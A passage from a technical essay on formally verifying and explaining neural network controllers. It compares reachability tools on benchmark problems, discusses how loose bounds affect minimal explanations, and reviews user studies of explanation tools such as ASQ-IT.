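|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 of 20 | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 12 s |
| Attitude control | 3 of 64 | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | – | unsupported |
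| Unicycle | 1 of 500 | 4 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s | 3,941 s |
| Quadrotor | 3 of 64 | 12 | 50 | – | – | unsupported |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 | 4 | 40 | – | – | unsupported |

The unicycle controller unrolled over 50 steps would have 25,000 hidden neurons, compared with 512 for an eight-step TurtleBot run. CLIPPER needed just over a minute, but it considers all the steps together only where a quicker step-by-step analysis fails. The starting states also cover a very small area (the unicycle's position varies by only 0.05 in each direction), which makes the problem easier than freeing a coordinate completely.

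*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition. None of its controllers has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 12 benchmarks. In the original problems, the physical system moves continuously between the controller's decisions. Akinwande and colleagues converted the problems to discrete steps, so the results can differ. On the original quadrotor problem, CORA succeeded in 30 seconds, while another tool, CROWN-Reach, had to divide the starting states into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes to succeed.

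A controller's training can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool. The navigation benchmark has two controllers of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA took 423 seconds to verify the one with standard training and 2 seconds to verify the one trained on sets of possible states instead of single states. Such training might also make controllers easier to explain.

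CROWN-Reach's analysis of the VerticalCAS benchmark comes close to explaining a run. VerticalCAS advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend, choosing from nine advisories. Its state consists of the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's climb rate, the time until the aircraft pass each other, and the previous advisory. CROWN-Reach let the starting altitude vary by four feet and fixed the other three features. In the cases it verified, it proved in about 0.3 seconds that only one advisory was possible at each of ten steps. In effect, it showed that the three fixed features determine the whole sequence of advisories, provided the starting altitude is in that range and the pilot responds in a fixed way.

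### Why bounds loosen from step to step

The simplest way to analyze a run is to compute a box around the possible states at each step and use that box as the input to the next step. A box records the lowest and highest value of each variable, but not how the variables are related, so it includes states that can't occur.

Suppose the possible states form an upright square that turns by 45 degrees at every step. An upright box around the turned square must be about 1.4 times as wide as the original square. At the next step, the analysis turns this larger box and draws an even larger one around it. After eight steps, the real square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

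Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA, which can use shapes with slanted sides, did better than CLIPPER on the unicycle. CLIPPER can reduce the problem by expressing later states in terms of the starting state, which preserves relations between variables and between steps. Splitting the states at later steps also helps, and made the final set of possible states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states did.

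More frequent decisions mean more opportunities for error to build up. In the CartPole benchmark, a controller balances a pole for ten seconds and acts every 0.02 seconds, for a total of 500 steps. CORA could verify it only after reducing the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original width. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest that the high frequency of the steps is why most tools fail.

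With loose bounds, the verifier in a deletion search may neither prove that the action stays the same nor find a counterexample. The search then has to keep the feature, even if an exact verifier would have freed it. The explanation stays correct but includes features that had no effect on the actions. In a long run, this probably affects features of the starting state most, because their influence passes through every later step. If the bounds are loose enough, the search can't free any features, and the explanation is the entire run.

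The MNIST results in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* give an idea of the size of this effect for single decisions. After 100 seconds, the search still had 507 pixels fixed when it used only the network with 10% of the neurons, compared with 204 when it could move on to larger networks.

### Which tools could explain a run?

Nobody has tested these tools inside the methods for explaining runs, so the following is inference from how each one works.

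Algorithm 1 of Selvey and colleagues looks like the easiest match because it tests one decision at a time, and merging neurons could speed up each test. FAME could also cover the whole sequence by using one budget for each rival action at each step. Any set of starting-state variables that stays within all the budgets could then be freed together. Ties would be a problem, though. If a robot gives two identical balls the same score, the budget for choosing the other ball would be zero, so FAME couldn't free any variable that might affect the comparison.

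Forward deletion should also work with the newer verifiers. When a TurtleBot turns, the features fixed at earlier steps determine some of the current ones, and the rest can take any value. Each query is then an ordinary verification query about one decision, so α,β-CROWN could replace Marabou. With nine features per step, FAME's batches would save few queries, so most of the gain would have to come from faster queries. Batches would matter much more for a controller that takes images as input, but explaining such a controller would require a transition relation describing how a camera image changes from one step to the next.

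The whole-run reading needs several copies of the controller in one query. Until recently, the competition's standard query format couldn't express this, but Ladner and colleagues report that the version released in 2026 can. CLIPPER already handles limits on the state at later steps, which include fixing a later feature. But its equations of motion assume a control signal that varies continuously, while a TurtleBot chooses among three separate actions. If the bounds don't determine which action the controller chooses, the tool has to follow each possibility separately. Seven undecided choices would give 3^7, or 2,187, cases.

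Loose bounds are riskiest in the backward search, which collects contrastive sets, because only a real counterexample proves that a set is contrastive. If the search ignored inconclusive results, it could miss a contrastive set, and the final hitting set might not be an explanation. To keep the result correct, the search would have to treat every inconclusive set as contrastive, but the explanation would then no longer be guaranteed to be a minimum. Inconclusive results may be rarer than they seem, because the search begins with queries that fix almost every feature, where bounds are tightest.

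## What explanation sets reveal about a controller

An explanation guarantees the actions in one run, but engineers usually want to know something broader, such as which sensors the controller relies on. A single explanation gives only part of the answer, and some of its features may reflect the environment's rules more than the controller.

### What one explanation proves

In state (1,1,1), the explanation {x3} guarantees that the three-feature controller chooses action c1 whenever x3 is 1, whatever the values of x1 and x2. The controller doesn't necessarily ignore x1 and x2, since the other minimal explanation, {x1,x2}, contains both and omits x3. An engineer who saw only one of these explanations could easily misjudge which inputs matter.

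If a feature t belongs to a minimal explanation E of a single decision, the controller responds to t in at least one situation. Since E is minimal, it fails without t, so some input agrees with the observed one on the rest of E but leads to a different action. Setting t in that input back to its observed value makes the input match all of E, so the controller chooses the observed action again. These two inputs differ only in t. For E = {x1,x2} and t = x1, they are (0,1,0), which gives c2, and (1,1,0), which gives c1.

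The argument also applies to the starting-state explanations of Selvey and colleagues. If t belongs to a minimal explanation, there are two starting states that differ only in t and lead to different action sequences. Every action has the same effect wherever it is applicable, so the two runs can't differ in any other variable until the controller chooses different actions.

It fails when rules connect the features, because setting t back to its observed value may create a situation that can't occur. That is how the indicator light could be part of a minimal explanation even though the controller ignores it.

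### In every explanation, in some or in none

*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature necessary for a decision if every minimal explanation contains it, relevant if at least one does, and irrelevant if none does. The table applies these definitions to three states of the three-feature controller.

| State | Action | Minimal explanations | Necessary | Relevant but not necessary | Irrelevant |
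|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | c1 | {x3} and {x1,x2} | none | x1, x2, x3 | none |
| (1,0,1) | c1 | {x3} | x3 | none | x1, x2 |
| (0,0,0) | c2 | {x1,x3} and {x2,x3} | x3 | x1, x2 | none |

These labels describe a decision, not the controller. x1 is irrelevant in state (1,0,1) but relevant in the other two.

*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) allows the word "because" only when a decision has a single minimal explanation. In state (1,0,1), the controller chooses c1 because x3 is 1. In state (1,1,1), no such statement is correct, but we can make the weaker statement that the controller would choose c1 even if x3 were 0, because x1 and x2 are both 1.

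With yes/no features, changing one necessary feature always changes the decision, but changing two at once may not. One of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers outputs 1 if z is 1 and x and y are equal. At (1,1,1) all three features are necessary, yet setting both x and y to 0 leaves the output at 1.

The necessary features are those that are contrastive on their own. As Huang and colleagues point out, one test per feature is therefore enough to find them, without listing all explanations.

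Relevance is much harder to decide. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that deciding it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for classifiers that consist of "and" conditions joined by "or". A neural network can encode such a classifier, so the same difficulty should apply to neural controllers. Listing every explanation isn't a practical alternative, because a decision can have exponentially many, as *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) notes.

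For short runs, the contrastive sets are a better way to label features. By the duality, a feature belongs to some minimal explanation exactly when it belongs to some minimal contrastive set. The backward search of Bassan and colleagues already collects contrastive sets, so it could probably label every feature with little extra computation once someone removed the sets that aren't minimal.

Testing features one step at a time can miss a feature that appears in every explanation of a run. Under the whole-run reading, the three-feature controller's two-step run has the minimal explanations ({x3}, ∅) and (∅, {x3}). Neither x3 at step 1 nor x3 at step 2 is in both, so neither is necessary, but every explanation includes x3 in at least one step. Freeing x3 at both steps at once reveals this. An eight-step GridWorld run would need eight such tests, one per variable, instead of 64 tests of one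 variable at one step.

Under the whole-run reading, x1 and x2 are irrelevant to this run, but under the forward-only reading they appear in ({x1,x2}, {x3}).

### Separating the controller from the environment

#### GridWorld

Bassan and colleagues describe their five-feature explanation of an eight-step run as a meaningful insight. It fixes part of the agent's location at the first step and one obstacle sensor at the sixth. It fixes no later position, and one obstacle reading can't determine seven moves, so the environment alone can't force this path and the controller must account for most of the moves.

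Four of the five features come from the first step, but the agent has only two coordinates, so at least two of the four must be target coordinates or obstacle readings. If none of the four were target coordinates, the agent would have taken the same path with the target anywhere else on the grid. That would suggest it had memorized a route instead of learning to find the target.

The sensor reading at step 6 may have influenced the controller's choice at that step or later, or it may only exclude histories in which the agent took a different route earlier. An engineer could find out by testing whether the four initial values alone determine the first five actions.

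#### Gripper

For nearly every number of balls, the Gripper explanations contain a quarter of the input, namely the room of each ball and of Robby, the robot. This regularity comes largely from the domain. With 14 balls, the run has 41 actions, exactly the number needed for seven trips with two balls each: 14 pickups, 14 drops and 13 moves between rooms. Robby can pick up a ball only in the room where the ball is, so the run depends on the starting room of every ball. Any controller that produced these actions would need the same facts in its explanation.

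The explanation also shows that the controller needed nothing else, apart from what the solver could infer about the grippers. This is informative because the controller's choices could have depended on some irrelevant detail. But the finding holds only for the given goal. Selvey and colleagues fix the goal in every solver call, so their explanations can't show whether the controller responds to it.

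#### Blocksworld

In a Blocksworld problem with three blocks, the goal is to have b3 on b2 and b1 on the table. The explanation contains three facts: b2 has nothing on it, b2 is on b1, and b1 is on the table. (The paper's description of the starting state puts b1 on b3 instead, so one is probably a misprint.) Selvey and colleagues explain that b3 doesn't need to be mentioned because it is obviously on the table.

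The controller has to pick up b3 to reach the goal, so it can't be ignoring that block. It can pick b3 up from the table only if b3 is on the table, so by Theorem 1 the explanation could omit this fact only if the solver had a rule that implied it. The omission is due to how blocks can be arranged and isn't evidence of how the network treats b3.

Rules can also make two explanations interchangeable. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, f3 is 1 exactly when f1 and f2 are both 1, so {f1,f2} and {f3} cover the same cases. A search returns one or the other depending on the order in which it deletes features, not on the controller.

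In classical planning, an engineer can separate the two influences by setting aside the starting facts that the actions' preconditions require. Any fact that remains in a minimal explanation, such as "sunny" in the toll-road example, is there because of the controller.

### Looking for faults

Selvey and colleagues suggest that finding a feature that shouldn't matter in a minimal explanation is a reason to question the controller. Finding one in a non-minimal explanation means very little, because the complete state is always an explanation and contains every feature.

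This distinction matters since a search may keep a feature only because the verifier ran out of time or its bounds were too loose. An engineer can check a suspicious feature by freeing it while the rest of the explanation stays fixed. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer can run the controller on it and see what it does differently.

A feature missing from an explanation can be just as informative as one that is included, and the explanation only has to be correct for this to hold. If a correct explanation of one forward move by a TurtleBot leaves out the lidar reading straight ahead, the robot would have driven forward even with an obstacle close in front of it, as long as the listed readings stayed the same.

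*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* gives a more precise rule for classifiers, that a decision is biased if all its minimal explanations contain a protected feature. In its examples, the decision about one applicant has four minimal explanations, and all of them contain a protected feature. Another decision has five, and only three contain a protected feature. Darwiche and Hirth show that the explanations of an unbiased decision can still prove that the classifier is biased, because the classifier must use the protected feature in some other case.

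The same reasoning applies to a sensor that the controller should ignore. If the sensor is in every explanation, changing its readings alone could have altered the observed actions. If it is in only some explanations, the others show that the actions didn't depend on it this time, but the controller may still react to it in another situation.

No published study seems to have found a real defect by noticing an unexpected feature in a minimal explanation of a run. Neither Bassan and colleagues nor Selvey and colleagues report one, and the latter wrote the controller with the sunny weather rule by hand. The nearest result comes from STACHE, which explains single decisions.

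### How decisions change during training

STACHE starts from the observed state and checks its neighbors, which differ from it by one step in a numerical variable or by one change in a category. If the controller chooses the same action in a neighbor, STACHE adds that state to the region and checks its neighbors too. If the action differs, STACHE records the neighbor as a counterexample. Elashkin and Grumberg only need to run the controller, so the network can have any structure, but the number of states has to be small enough to search.

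One study followed a taxi controller through training. Four variables define the controller's 500 states: the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination.

| Situation | Training | Action | States in the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger is at the taxi | none | north, into a wall | 9 |
| Passenger is at the taxi | half | pick up | 3 |
| Passenger is at the taxi | complete | pick up | 3 |
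| Taxi must drive to the passenger | half | north, the wrong way | 1 |
| Taxi must drive to the passenger | complete | south | 125 |

The region shrank for the pickup, which is right only in very specific situations, and grew for driving south, which is right in many situations. The size of the region alone therefore doesn't show whether a decision is good.

The pickup also shows that a region can reveal something an explanation set can't. The three pickup states differ only in the destination, which Elashkin and Grumberg describe as irrelevant to whether a pickup is allowed. But there are four possible destinations, so the fourth must change the action. It is probably the passenger's current location, which would leave no trip to make. A formal explanation would have to include the destination because of that one value, and the engineer wouldn't learn from it that the other three all lead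 to a pickup.

In MiniGrid, an agent has to cross a 6-by-6 grid to a goal. In one state where a trained agent moved forward, the region contained only two states, and Elashkin and Grumberg take this as a sign of fragile behavior. That conclusion seems too strong, because an agent that faces another way often should turn instead of moving forward. They also found that in some situations the agent would steer into a wall if it were facing another way, a flaw that standard evaluation had missed. This is better evidence that exact explanations can reveal faults, although the paper doesn't show the flaw causing a failed run.

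To cover sequences, Elashkin and Grumberg propose extending the regions to "robustness tubes" around whole trajectories, but they leave this to future work.

### What the sets leave out

The definitions of explanations refer only to the controller's inputs and actions. Two networks that always choose the same actions therefore have the same explanations, even if one has memorized a table and the other computes a route. An explanation can show that a sensor reading affected a turn, but not what the network computed from it. Bassan and colleagues mention studying the features in hidden layers as a possible extension.

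Each explanation also covers only a small part of what the controller does. Suppose the four initial values in the GridWorld example are the coordinates of the agent and the target. Then only the four obstacle sensors are free at the start, and they have 81 combinations. The explanation would cover at most 81 of the 810,000 possible combinations of starting values, or 0.01%. An engineer who wants to understand the controller in general would need explanations of many different runs.

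The sets also don't reveal a controller's goal. An explanation guarantees exact actions, but the same actions can serve different goals. If an agent walks to a target in the top right corner, it may be following the target's coordinates, or it may head for that corner wherever the target is. To distinguish the two, we would need either an explanation that leaves out the target's position or runs with the target elsewhere.

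### Whether explanations help people

Nobody seems to have tested whether formal explanations of runs help people understand a controller. Research on explanations more broadly gives little reason to assume they do. Rawshan and Wang (2026) write in *CoAX* that, in recent user evaluations, explanations still often fail to improve people's understanding and decisions.

One result does favor sufficient conditions over importance scores. In *Beyond Attribution* (2024), participants received an explanation of an image classifier's output and predicted whether the classifier would give new images the same label. Their precision was 8.1% higher with sufficient conditions than with scores. In a second task, participants predicted whether the label would change, and counterfactual explanations raised precision by 14.2%. However, the sufficient conditions were approximate, and each explained a single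 classification.

The best evidence on sequences comes from *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025), which presents a system for searching recordings of a controller. A user chooses a start, an end and a constraint from menus, for example "starts in lane 1, ends in lane 4, and stays behind another car throughout". The system translates these choices into temporal logic and returns matching video clips.

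In the first study, 40 people without special training learned to use the system for a simulated car on a highway. Amitai and colleagues excluded two who finished unusually fast. On four of the six multiple-choice questions, about 90% of the remaining participants answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most errors came from confusing positions such as "behind" and "in front of" or from misunderstanding the constraints. People without a background in logic can evidently learn to ask precise questions about sequences, but they find conditions that apply over time harder.

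In the second study, 13 graduate students tried to find a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it tried to hit other cars. Eight students used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that an older tool, HIGHLIGHTS, had selected as important.

| | ASQ-IT | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 8 | 5 |
| Average score for first hypotheses, out of 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
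| Average final score, out of 3 | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Students whose final answer was exactly right | 4 | 1 |

The students formed their first hypotheses after watching two clips of the fault, before using either tool. The ASQ-IT group's scores then rose while the HIGHLIGHTS group's fell, but the scoring exaggerates the contrast. A first answer could earn two points by listing the right trigger among several guesses, but the final answer had to be a single guess worth zero, one or three points. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS students started with two points, so their scores had to change. The groups were also too small for a statistical test, and Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one task in one domain.

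The students' comments explain the difference better than the scores do. ASQ-IT users could request clips that might disprove a hypothesis, while HIGHLIGHTS users complained that they had no control over what they saw. One of them said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help, because they needed to refute a hypothesis and kept seeing the same behavior.

A verifier's counterexamples serve the same purpose. If a student suspected that being above another car was enough to trigger the fault, a counterexample would show the car driving normally while above another one in a different lane. Recorded clips include such a case only if it happened during recording, whereas a verifier can search every situation the environment model allows.
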